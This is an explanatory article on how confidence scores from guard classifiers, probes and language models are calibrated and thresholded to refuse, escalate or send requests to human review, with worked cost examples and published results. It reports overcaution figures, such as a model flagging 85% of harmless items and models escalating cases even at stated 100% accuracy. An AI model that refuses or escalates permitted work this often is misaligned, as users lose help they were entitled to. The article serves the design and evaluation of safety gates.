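# Which calibration guarantees a confidence score needs before it gates an AI safety decision

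## What is a confidence gate, and what does it mean for its score to be calibrated?

A confidence gate is a rule that decides how an AI system handles a case based on a score. The system gives each case a gate score p between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of a bad outcome, such as a request being harmful or a model's answer being wrong. If p is below a threshold τ, the case goes through. If p is at or above τ, the gate flags the case, and the system refuses, passes it to another model or sends it to a person. Flagging a harmless case is a false alarm, and letting a harmful one through is a miss.

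Anthropic put such gates in front of Claude Fable 5 when it launched the model in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When one fires, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic set them cautiously, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, and found that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August it retrained the biology classifier and, in its own tests, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Raising the threshold τ on the same scores reduces false alarms but increases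 misses, whereas retraining can improve the scores themselves and so reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

Other gates trigger an outright refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic with two gates. A detector that uses very little computation scores every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the first gate escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first gate because each one only adds some computation.

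On social media platforms, the last resort is often a human reviewer. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes separate systems for the score and the gate. One model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and another system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team. Meta orders the reviewers' queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and the likelihood of a violation, so the score is only one input. A model can also abstain when it is unsure. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that *ResponseGuard*, a guard model that screens text and images, had an error rate of 17.2% when it ruled on every case. When it abstained on the half it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%.

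### Where the score comes from

The commonest source is the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each it computes a number called a logit for every token it might write. A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion: take the logits of the two label words, ignore all others, and compute

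p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

Logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe" give p = 0.88. General-purpose models can produce the same kind of number. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked six of them a two-option question about each of roughly 1,400 items and recorded the probability of the option letter that meant "flag". The answer format affected the results, since swapping the two letters reversed the balance between false alarms and misses in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

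A stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. Hu collected these answers on a scale from 1 to 10. This method doesn't need logits, which are unavailable for some commercial models, but the scores are coarse.

A probe reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues has the form p = σ(W·ψ + b), where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are weights learned from labelled exchanges, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe averages its output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the gate. It adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a mid-sized open model, the probe needs roughly 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

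A guard model can produce a score without predicting a label word. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained one that estimates the log-likelihood of the text under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe", then passes the difference through the sigmoid function σ. Using σ this way assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a difference of zero gives p = 0.5. If only one request in a hundred is unsafe, p should be 0.01 for the same difference. An operator therefore can't treat a score as a usable probability just because a sensible formula produced a number between 0 and 1.

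### Two kinds of confidence

A gate can use either the probability p that an item is harmful or the model's confidence in its own verdict. If the model calls an item harmful whenever p is above 0.5, its confidence in the verdict is max(p, 1−p). Items with p = 0.97 and p = 0.03 therefore have the same verdict confidence, 0.97, but a gate that blocks harmful items must block the first and allow the second. A gate that sends doubtful cases to a reviewer can use verdict confidence, because it should send only cases where p is near 0.5.

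*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi et al., 2026) builds a moderation queue on verdict confidence. It feeds the first model's token probabilities, stated confidence and a few other signals into a second, simpler model trained to predict the probability that the first model's verdict is correct. If that probability reaches a threshold, the system accepts the verdict; otherwise a person reviews the case. One minus that probability is a gate score whose bad outcome is a wrong verdict. The score does not indicate whether the item is harmful, and an operator who read it that way would let through every threat detected with high confidence.

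### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of the outcome. Among all the requests that get 0.6, 60% should turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other value. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write this as E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that the score p(x) takes, where y is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. The definition applies to groups of cases that share a score, so it does not determine the right score for any single case. One calibrated system can give a request 0.6 while another gives it 0.3, because they group it with different requests.

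Calibration lets the operator of a gate treat the score p as a true probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) splits this benefit into two guarantees, which hold whatever loss is assigned to each kind of mistake. Under "no surprises", the average loss the operator calculates from the scores equals the average loss that occurs. Under "no regrets", no other rule that uses only p does better than acting as if p were the true probability. An operator who derives τ from the losses assigned to false alarms and misses relies on both guarantees.

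Real scores are never perfectly calibrated, and the usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average absolute gap between the score and the true frequency at that score, E|E[y | p] − p|. With a finite sample, analysts sort the cases into bins by score and compute

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |rₖ − sₖ|,

where bin k holds nₖ of the N cases, rₖ is the fraction of them with the bad outcome and sₖ is their average score. Suppose that a classifier scores 1,000 requests and, to keep the arithmetic simple, uses only three values.

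| Score | Requests | Harmful | Fraction harmful | Gap | Gap × share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.071. More than half of it comes from the middle bin, which holds a fifth of the requests. For comparison, Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 0.0875 for their guard model and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a more conventional guard model.

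Papers on guard models often compute ECE on verdict confidence, comparing max(p, 1−p) with the fraction of correct verdicts, as Liu and colleagues do. The result can differ from the ECE of p itself, which compares p with the fraction of harmful requests. Suppose 100 requests score 0.9, of which 80 are harmful, and another 100 score 0.1, of which none are. The score overstates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10. Verdict confidence is 0.9 for every request, and 180 of the 200 verdicts are correct, so the ECE on verdict confidence is zero. A published ECE on verdict confidence therefore does not establish whether a blocking gate can use p as the probability of harm.

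### Calibration, ranking and sharpness

Ranking, meaning whether riskier cases get higher scores, is separate from calibration. One measure of ranking is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Sharpness is how much scores vary from case to case. In the example above, 154 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, so a classifier that gave every request a score of 0.154 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about any predictor that always outputs the average.

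Replacing the three scores 0.05, 0.50 and 0.90 with the observed frequencies 0.02, 0.30 and 0.80 removes the calibration error on these 1,000 requests. The adjustment is strictly increasing, meaning a higher old score always becomes a higher new one, so the requests stay in the same order.

| Classifier | ECE | Harmful outscores harmless | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.071 | 90% | 0.29 |
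| Adjusted scores | 0 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Always 0.154 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Real models can also be better calibrated but worse at ranking their errors. Of the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE, 0.127, against 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B. Yet when a reviewer takes the half of the items on which the model is least confident, the error rate on the rest is 8% for Gemma, down from 17% on all items, and 25% for OLMo, down from 32%. Gemma's confidence is further from its accuracy, but it makes fewer mistakes and ranks them better. When Hu compared two scores from each model, stated confidence had the lower ECE for all six models, but token probabilities were better at ranking the errors. Stated confidence may not keep that advantage in another system, because Hu's tests used one standard prompt, and Bachar and colleagues cite earlier studies that found stated confidence poorly calibrated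 and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

A score can also be too sharp. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examines a guard that writes out its reasoning before it rules, and finds that 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one. That leaves almost no choice of threshold. When τ was high enough to limit false alarms to 1% of harmless cases, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

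"Calibrated" has a second meaning in this field. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their classifiers to a 0.1% refusal rate on a public collection of chats, meaning they choose τ so that one chat in a thousand scores above it. This procedure depends only on how the scores rank the chats. Any strictly increasing change to the scores, with τ changed to match, gives the same gate, so p need not be a probability. The scores need to be calibrated in the statistical sense when someone sets τ independently of the data, as a level of risk they have decided not to accept.

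### How recalibration works

Recalibration adjusts the scores of a trained model with the help of labelled cases, and leaves the model itself alone. Four methods are standard.

Temperature scaling divides the logit of the score, log(p/(1−p)), by a single number T and converts the result back to a probability. Analysts choose the T that makes the labels of held-out cases most probable. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. Hu needed T values from 2.7 to 9.0 for the six general-purpose models, and the scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

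Platt scaling computes the new score as σ(a·z + b), where z is the logit and a and b are fitted to labelled cases. Adding b lets it correct scores that are all too high or all too low, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Isotonic regression replaces the fixed curve with the best-fitting function that never decreases. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, goes through the cases in order of score. Wherever a group has a lower rate of harm than the lower-scoring group next to it, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their combined rate. This creates ties but never reverses the order of two cases.

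Histogram binning groups labelled cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the rate of harm in its bin. All cases in a bin then get the same score, and if a bin has a lower rate of harm than the bin below it, the method reverses their order.

Recalibration can change a gate's decisions even when it preserves the ranking of p. Temperature scaling does not change a score of 0.5, so the verdicts of Hu's models, which use that threshold, all stayed the same. At any other threshold, decisions can change. With T = 2.7, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.25, so a gate with τ = 0.1 now stops a request it would have let through. Platt scaling can also reorder a review queue that puts the least confident verdicts first. If it lowers every logit by 0.5, scores of 0.40 and 0.70 become 0.29 and 0.59 and keep their order, but the verdict confidences go from 0.60 and 0.70 to 0.71 and 0.59, so the reviewer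 now sees the second case first.

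## Which mistakes cost most, and where do they put the threshold?

The right threshold for a gate depends on how much its two kinds of mistake cost. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a case with score p is a mistake if the case is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so flagging costs (1 − p) · c_false alarm on average. Letting the case through costs p · c_miss on average. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p) · c_false alarm ≤ p · c_miss, which rearranges to

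p ≥ τ = c_false alarm / (c_false alarm + c_miss).

The threshold τ depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, τ is 0.5, and if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, τ is 0.1.

If an operator judges a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is τ = 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The gate then flags a request even if it is 99% likely to be harmless, because the operator would accept 99 false alarms to stop one harmful request.

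With these costs, a small error in the score can add a large cost. Suppose 10,000 requests score 0.008, but 2% are harmful. The gate lets them all through, and the 200 misses cost 19,800 units. Flagging them all would have caused 9,800 false alarms at a cost of 9,800 units, so an error of 0.012 in the score adds 10,000 units. Suppose another 10,000 requests score 0.60, but only 40% are harmful. This error is more than sixteen times as large but adds no cost, because the gate should flag requests at either 0.40 or 0.60. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, which is close to zero for severe harms.

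Published error weights can look very different from 99 to 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose τ to minimise a weighted average of error rates on labelled data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never trigger the gate, but that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable.

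The weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for misses apply to error rates, not to single requests. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the weight of 50 would be spread over 999 harmless requests for every attack, or about 0.05 each, so a single miss would count about 100 times as much as a single false alarm. An operator who put the ratio of 50 to 5 into the formula would get τ = 0.91 instead of about 0.01. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing τ directly on labelled data.

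### Adding human review

Many gates can send an item to human review as well as allow or refuse it. Suppose that allowing a harmful item has a loss of 100, refusing a harmless one has a loss of 10, and human review always gives the right answer with a loss of 2. If p is the probability that the item is harmful, the expected losses are 100p for allowing, 2 for review and 10(1 − p) for refusing.

| Score p | Allow | Review | Refuse | Cheapest action |
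|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 9.9 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 9.5 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2 | 5 | Review |
| 0.90 | 90 | 2 | 1 | Refuse |

Allowing has an expected loss of 100p, refusing has 10(1 − p), and review has 2. The gate therefore allows when p is below 0.02, sends the case to review when p is between 0.02 and 0.8, and refuses when p is above 0.8. Without review, it would switch from allowing to refusing at p = 10/110, or about 0.09, where both actions have an expected loss of about 9.1. Review is worth having as long as its expected loss is below that.

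In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems that accept an AI's answer, reject it or send it for an expensive check, such as inspection by a person. They prove that if the cheap check's score is calibrated, some optimal rule has two thresholds and uses the expensive check only for scores between them.

Their proof and the example both assume that the expensive check is always right. If reviewers wrongly cleared a tenth of the harmful items, review would cost 2 + 10p. The first cut point would rise only from 0.02 to 0.022, but the second would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, because refusing an item that is fairly likely to be harmful would be safer than sending it to an unreliable reviewer.

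### What a calibrated score promises

These calculations treat p as the true probability of harm. Calibration justifies this through the two guarantees introduced above, "no surprises" and "no regrets". Gopalan and colleagues state them for any set of actions and any loss ℓ(a, y), the cost of action a when the outcome is y. Someone who trusts the score picks the action

κ(p) = the a that minimises p · ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p) · ℓ(a, 0).

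Let ỹ be an imaginary outcome that is 1 with probability p. The guarantees are then:

- No surprises: E[ℓ(κ(p), y)] = E[ℓ(κ(p), ỹ)]. The average cost incurred equals the cost predicted from the scores.
- No regrets: E[ℓ(κ(p), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(κ′(p), y)] for every other rule κ′ that uses only the score.

Both hold because, when the score is calibrated, the expression κ minimises equals each action's true average cost over the cases with score p.

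A miscalibrated score can break the guarantee that costs match the forecast without breaking the guarantee that the gate picks the lowest-cost action, and vice versa. Suppose the three-action gate gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.01, but 1.5% of them are harmful. It allows them all, and the cost is 1,500 instead of the predicted 1,000. Allowing them was still the right choice, since review would have cost 2,000. Suppose instead that 1,000 requests score 0.05, but only 1% are harmful. The gate sends them to review, which costs 2,000 as predicted, but allowing them all would have cost 1,000. An operator who checks only whether costs match the forecast would not notice this waste.

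"No regrets" compares κ only with rules that use the same score, so a better score could still lower the cost. For example, the earlier classifier that scored every request 0.154 satisfies both guarantees, but the three-action gate would send all of those requests to review. Kiyani and colleagues show that the lowest achievable cost with a calibrated score is the lowest expected cost of any action in each case, averaged over all cases. This average falls as more scores move close to 0 or 1, where the gate can act without the expensive review.

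### Escalation costs in content moderation

Bachar and colleagues estimated such costs in dollars for their moderation system, which sends doubtful verdicts to a person. They priced a review as the reviewer's time times the hourly wage, and an undetected error as the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error. They tested the system on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos, using verdicts from nine language models, and compared it with simpler rules based on token probabilities.

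For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the system sent 148 verdicts to reviewers, while the best of the simpler rules sent 331. The system's reported cost was $38, compared with $132 for that rule and $127 for trusting every verdict. Results varied more on the videos, where the system cost more than trusting every verdict for two of the nine models.

The $38 figure greatly understates the system's cost. When a reviewer catches an error, the formula correctly leaves out the cost of that error, but then also subtracts it from the cost of the review. The published numbers imply that reviewers caught about 100 of the 150 errors. Counting the cost of each of the 148 reviews and 50 remaining errors once gives about $123. That is much less than the simpler rule's cost of about $219, but only about $4 less than the cost of having no reviewers.

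Review could hardly have saved much when it cost 0.64 times as much as an error. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) notes that a rule published by Chow in 1970 implies that, with two possible labels and equal costs for both mistakes, abstaining is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an error. This is because the system can reverse any yes-or-no verdict that a calibrated score shows is more likely wrong than right, so the risk of error never has to exceed 50%. Review is much more attractive when a miss is severe, as in the three-action example, where review costs a fiftieth as much as a miss.

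### Reviewer time as a price

Reviewers can also run out of time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate that a platform moderator handles 600 to 800 items a day. If a gate sent 2% of a million requests to review, the 20,000 items would take one person 25 to 33 working days.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) includes such a limit as either a hard cap on spending or a weight on cost that the operator trades off against other aims. An operator with a hard cap can often find the best rule by raising the penalty for each review until the number of reviews fits the cap. In the three-action example, raising the penalty from 2 to 5 moves the cut points from 0.02 and 0.8 to 0.05 and 0.5. The gate then allows some of the items it would have reviewed before and refuses others.

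As the price of review rises further, the range of scores that go to review shrinks towards p = 0.09, where review saves the most. At its original price, review saves about 7 at p = 0.09 but only 3 at p = 0.5, where refusing costs just 5. Reserving scarce reviewers for items with p near 0.5 is right only when both mistakes cost the same.

A review also delays other work, and the delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human attention as a queue. For tasks of a given length and variability, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. This ratio is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy, so an extra review delays other work far more in a busy team. The model implies that reviewers who respond rationally to congestion will check only riskier outputs and spend less time on each. Errors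 they miss can come back as extra work and lengthen the queue. The best thresholds can therefore change with workload even if the scores and the harms stay the same.

### When to call a costlier classifier

A second opinion can also come from a larger model, which takes more computation. Kramár and colleagues use their probe's score alone when it is very low or very high, and send the requests in between to a Gemini model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade like this could achieve a lower error than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the computation. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to the larger model increased the error.

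Calling the larger model more often can do harm because it is sometimes wrong where the probe is right. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report on a wrist. The probe correctly judged the conversation low-stakes, scoring it 0.051, while the larger model scored it nearly 1. A rule that delegates the most uncertain cases in each batch still sent it to the larger model, which made the result worse.

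Pona and colleagues therefore define the value of delegating a case as

v = P_expert(correct label) − P_probe(correct label).

The system can't compute v for a live case because the correct label isn't available. Instead, a second probe, trained on labelled cases, predicts v, and the system calls the larger model only when the prediction exceeds a threshold. On four datasets, with calls limited to 35% of cases, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule when the larger model was strong. When the model being called was weaker on average than the first probe, the advantage was 6.6 points, and the method called that model on only about 35% of cases even when the budget allowed more.

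This measure of value treats all errors alike, so raising the probability of the correct label by 0.2 counts the same for a harmful request as for a harmless one. An operator who considers missing a harmful request 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one would need to give far more weight to improvements on harmful requests.

### Do language models apply the threshold themselves?

A developer could tell a language model what mistakes cost and let it decide when to ask for help, instead of building a separate gate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that the model should escalate if its probability of being right is below 1 − c_escalate/c_error. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, this threshold is 75%. The paper also proves that a constant bias in the model's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. A model that is overconfident by ten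 points would in effect use a threshold of 65%, and the expected cost grows with the size of the bias.

They then tested eight models on predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxicity ratings of comments and film preferences. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases but did not mention costs. They estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so these two would escalate more than half of the cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

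The researchers then told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and measured how often their decisions matched the 75% rule.

| Model | Baseline | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

After fine-tuning on worked calculations, Qwen made the right decision almost 100% of the time, even on a task that was not in the training data. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. When one kind of mistake counted four times as much as the other, it then made the right decision only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught the model to do the calculation, but the calculation still needed a reliable probability as input.

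Some internal signal of confidence affects whether models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. They also gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain. It abstained half the time when its confidence, after temperature scaling, was about 77%. That figure may partly reflect the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

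When the prompt stated a threshold, GPT-4o responded to it but did not follow it accurately. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The models also differed in how much weight they gave to their own confidence. If a model followed the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset one point of the stated threshold. It offset 1.8 points in GPT-4o, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma.

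In smaller models, a threshold stated in the prompt can have little or no effect on how often they abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so answering had the higher expected score only if the probability of being right was above t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher t should never reduce abstention. An operator who saw only the 91% might conclude that the model was responding to the threshold, when it was mostly responding to the wording.

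Applying the threshold outside the model fixes this. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, recalibrated the resulting probability with isotonic regression, and kept the answer only if the probability was above t. The system then answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Without recalibration, it scored lower at t = 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on every question. The labelled questions used for recalibration also had to resemble the new ones. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, again with t = 0.75, the system also scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

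## What does a low expected calibration error promise, and what does it miss?

A low ECE limits regret, the extra expected loss from treating the gate score as a true probability instead of using the best decision rule based on the same score. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that regret never exceeds the ECE at any threshold, provided that the losses assigned to a false alarm and a miss add up to one.

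On that scale, a false alarm costs τ and a miss costs 1 − τ. Take all the cases with score v, and let r be the fraction of them that are harmful. Flagging them costs τ(1 − r) per case, and letting them through costs (1 − τ)r. The difference is r − τ, so the wrong choice costs an extra |r − τ|. The gate makes the wrong choice only if τ lies between v and r, and then |r − τ| is at most |r − v|, the calibration gap at that score. Averaging over all scores gives

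regret ≤ ECE.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, recalibrating a score can't raise the average payoff by more than twice its ECE. This bound holds for any number of actions and for every threshold, so it applies equally to operators who weigh errors differently.

The bound is sometimes almost exact. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of cases are harmful, and the score is 0.74 for every harmful case and 0.76 for every harmless one. With τ = 0.75, the gate gets every case wrong, and its regret is 0.375 when the score's ECE is 0.385. The bound is very loose in an example from Hu and Wu, where half the cases score 0.4 when the true rate is 0.2, and the other half score 0.6 when the true rate is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but at τ = 0.5 the regret is zero because both scores are on the same side of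 the threshold as their true rates. At other thresholds the regret is at most 0.1, since no threshold can fall between the score and the true rate for both halves.

The operator converts the regret back to real costs by multiplying it by the sum of the two costs. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, an ECE of 0.01 allows an extra cost of up to 1 per request. Refusing every request would have a total cost of at most 1 per request, so with any higher ECE, the bound can't rule out that the gate does worse than that. Published ECEs for guard models are much higher. The lowest average that Lek and colleagues report, 0.0875, allows an extra cost of up to 8.75 per request. They measured it on verdict confidence, and the ECE of p itself is at least as high, because combining scores of p and 1 − p can cancel gaps but can't create them.

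### When harm is rare

ECE can be tiny even when the scores are wrong for most of the harmful requests. Suppose a gate with a threshold of τ = 0.01 handles a million requests. It correctly scores 990,000 of them at 0.0001, so 99 of those are harmful. It scores the other 10,000 at 0.005, but 5% of those, or 500, are harmful. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.045 = 0.00045, almost 200 times lower than the figure from Lek and colleagues. But both scores are below the threshold, so the gate lets all 599 harmful requests through. With correct scores, it would have stopped 500 of them.

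Those 500 misses are as bad as 49,500 false alarms, and stopping them would have caused 9,500 false alarms. The excess loss is therefore 40,000. Dividing this by 100, the sum of the losses from one miss and one false alarm, and by a million requests gives a scaled regret of 0.0004, so the bound holds. The regret is small because it averages the damage over a million requests, nearly all of them harmless.

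The ECE also doesn't depend on whether an error in the score changes a decision, or on which kind of wrong decision results. In each row below, the gate correctly scores 990,000 requests at 0.0001 and is off by 0.045 on the other 10,000, so the ECE is always 0.00045.

| Score of the 10,000 | True rate | Gate's action | Best action | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | Allow | Flag | 40,000 |
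| 0.05 | 0.005 | Flag | Allow | 5,000 |
| 0.095 | 0.05 | Flag | Flag | 0 |

When harm is this rare, a low ECE is easy to get. Scoring every request zero would give an ECE of only 0.0006. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists ECE's dependence on the scale of the probabilities among its weaknesses. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) warns that a large majority of negative cases can dominate ECE and make it misleading, and proposes a reweighted version.

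Binning can hide still more error. With ten equal-width bins, every score below 0.1 falls into the same bin, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the 990,000 requests had scored 0.00055 instead of 0.0001, all the scores would have added up to 594.5 expected harmful requests, close to the actual 599. The binned ECE would have fallen to 0.0000045, although the true ECE would have doubled to about 0.0009. Narrower bins near the threshold would reveal this error, but Rossellini and colleagues show that, in general, no method can reliably estimate ECE from a finite sample.

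### Zero ECE without any information

Like the earlier classifier that always gave 0.154, one that gave all million requests the base rate, 0.000599, would have zero ECE and zero regret but couldn't separate any two requests. The miscalibrated score was more useful because an operator with labelled data could recalibrate it, or lower τ to 0.005, and stop the 500 harmful requests, which no adjustment to a constant score can do.

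Choosing models by their measured ECE favours uninformative scores. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every score with the average score never raises the measured ECE, whatever the sample. It also shows that reporting the exact probabilities can give a much higher measured ECE. Suppose each case has a different probability of a bad outcome, between 1/3 and 2/3, and these probabilities average 0.5. A system that reports them exactly has an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, since each score occurs only once and the outcome is always 0 or 1. If a system always reports 0.5 instead, its measured ECE shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

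Hartline and colleagues propose a different measure whose expected value is lowest when the reported scores are the true probabilities. This removes the incentive to report something else, but a constant score equal to the base rate still approaches zero error as the sample grows, because the measure is still one of calibration.

*JUCAL* (2026) points out that a developer can artificially reduce expected calibration error (ECE) by replacing a model's confidence in each verdict with its overall accuracy. A moderator that is right 83% of the time could report 83% confidence in every verdict and have an ECE of zero, but reviewers could no longer use the scores to decide which verdicts to check.

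### Equal ECE, different mistakes

Hu's *Safety-Flag* shows how little ECE can reveal about real moderators. It takes about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The benchmarks cover general harms (BeaverTails and Aegis), harmless prompts that look dangerous (XSTest), immoral actions (Ethics), jailbreak-style prompts (WildGuard), offensive dialogue (ToxiChat) and implicit attacks on social groups (ToxiGen). Hu tested six general-purpose models and four guard models, using a threshold of 0.5 and measuring ECE on verdict confidence. The last column gives the error rate on the half of the verdicts in which the model is most confident, after a reviewer takes the other half.

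| Model | ECE | Harmful items missed | False alarms | Error rate | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 9% | 19% | 14% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 54% | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 8% | 27% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 26% | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 10% | 40% | 26% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 8% | 85% | 46% | 33% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo have nearly the same ECE, but OLMo misses six times as many harmful items. Review also helps OLMo less, because the half of the items that goes to reviewers contains about 84% of Qwen's errors but only 62% of OLMo's. A random half would contain 50%. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision, but among the five ranked models, OLMo still has both the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate.

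Measuring ECE separately on harmful and harmless items makes the mistakes visible. Llama's ECE is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it confidently labels nearly everything harmful and so is usually right about harmful items and wrong about harmless ones. OLMo's ECE is 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Its accuracy figures imply that it is overconfident on harmful items and slightly underconfident on harmless ones, so the two gaps partly cancel in the overall ECE, which is (0.310 − 0.063)/2, or about 0.12.

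These separate figures don't measure calibration alone, because even a perfectly calibrated score shows gaps between confidence and accuracy when the items are sorted by their true label. Suppose ten requests each score 0.3 for harm, and three of them are harmful. The verdict on each is "harmless" with a confidence of 0.7, and it is right for seven of the ten. It is wrong for all three harmful requests, so the ECE on those is 0.7.

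Temperature scaling reduced Llama's ECE from 0.368 to 0.118, below OLMo's unscaled ECE. But it changed no verdicts, so Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items. Scaling helps only if the operator uses the corrected probabilities, for example by moving the threshold to reflect how bad each type of error is.

The guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models on average and raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50%. Aegis had the lowest ECE of the four guards, 0.076, compared with 0.092 for WildGuard. But WildGuard missed fewer harmful items (11%, compared with 17% for Aegis) and flagged fewer harmless ones (13%, compared with 19%). Both were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same name, which may have made their results look better.

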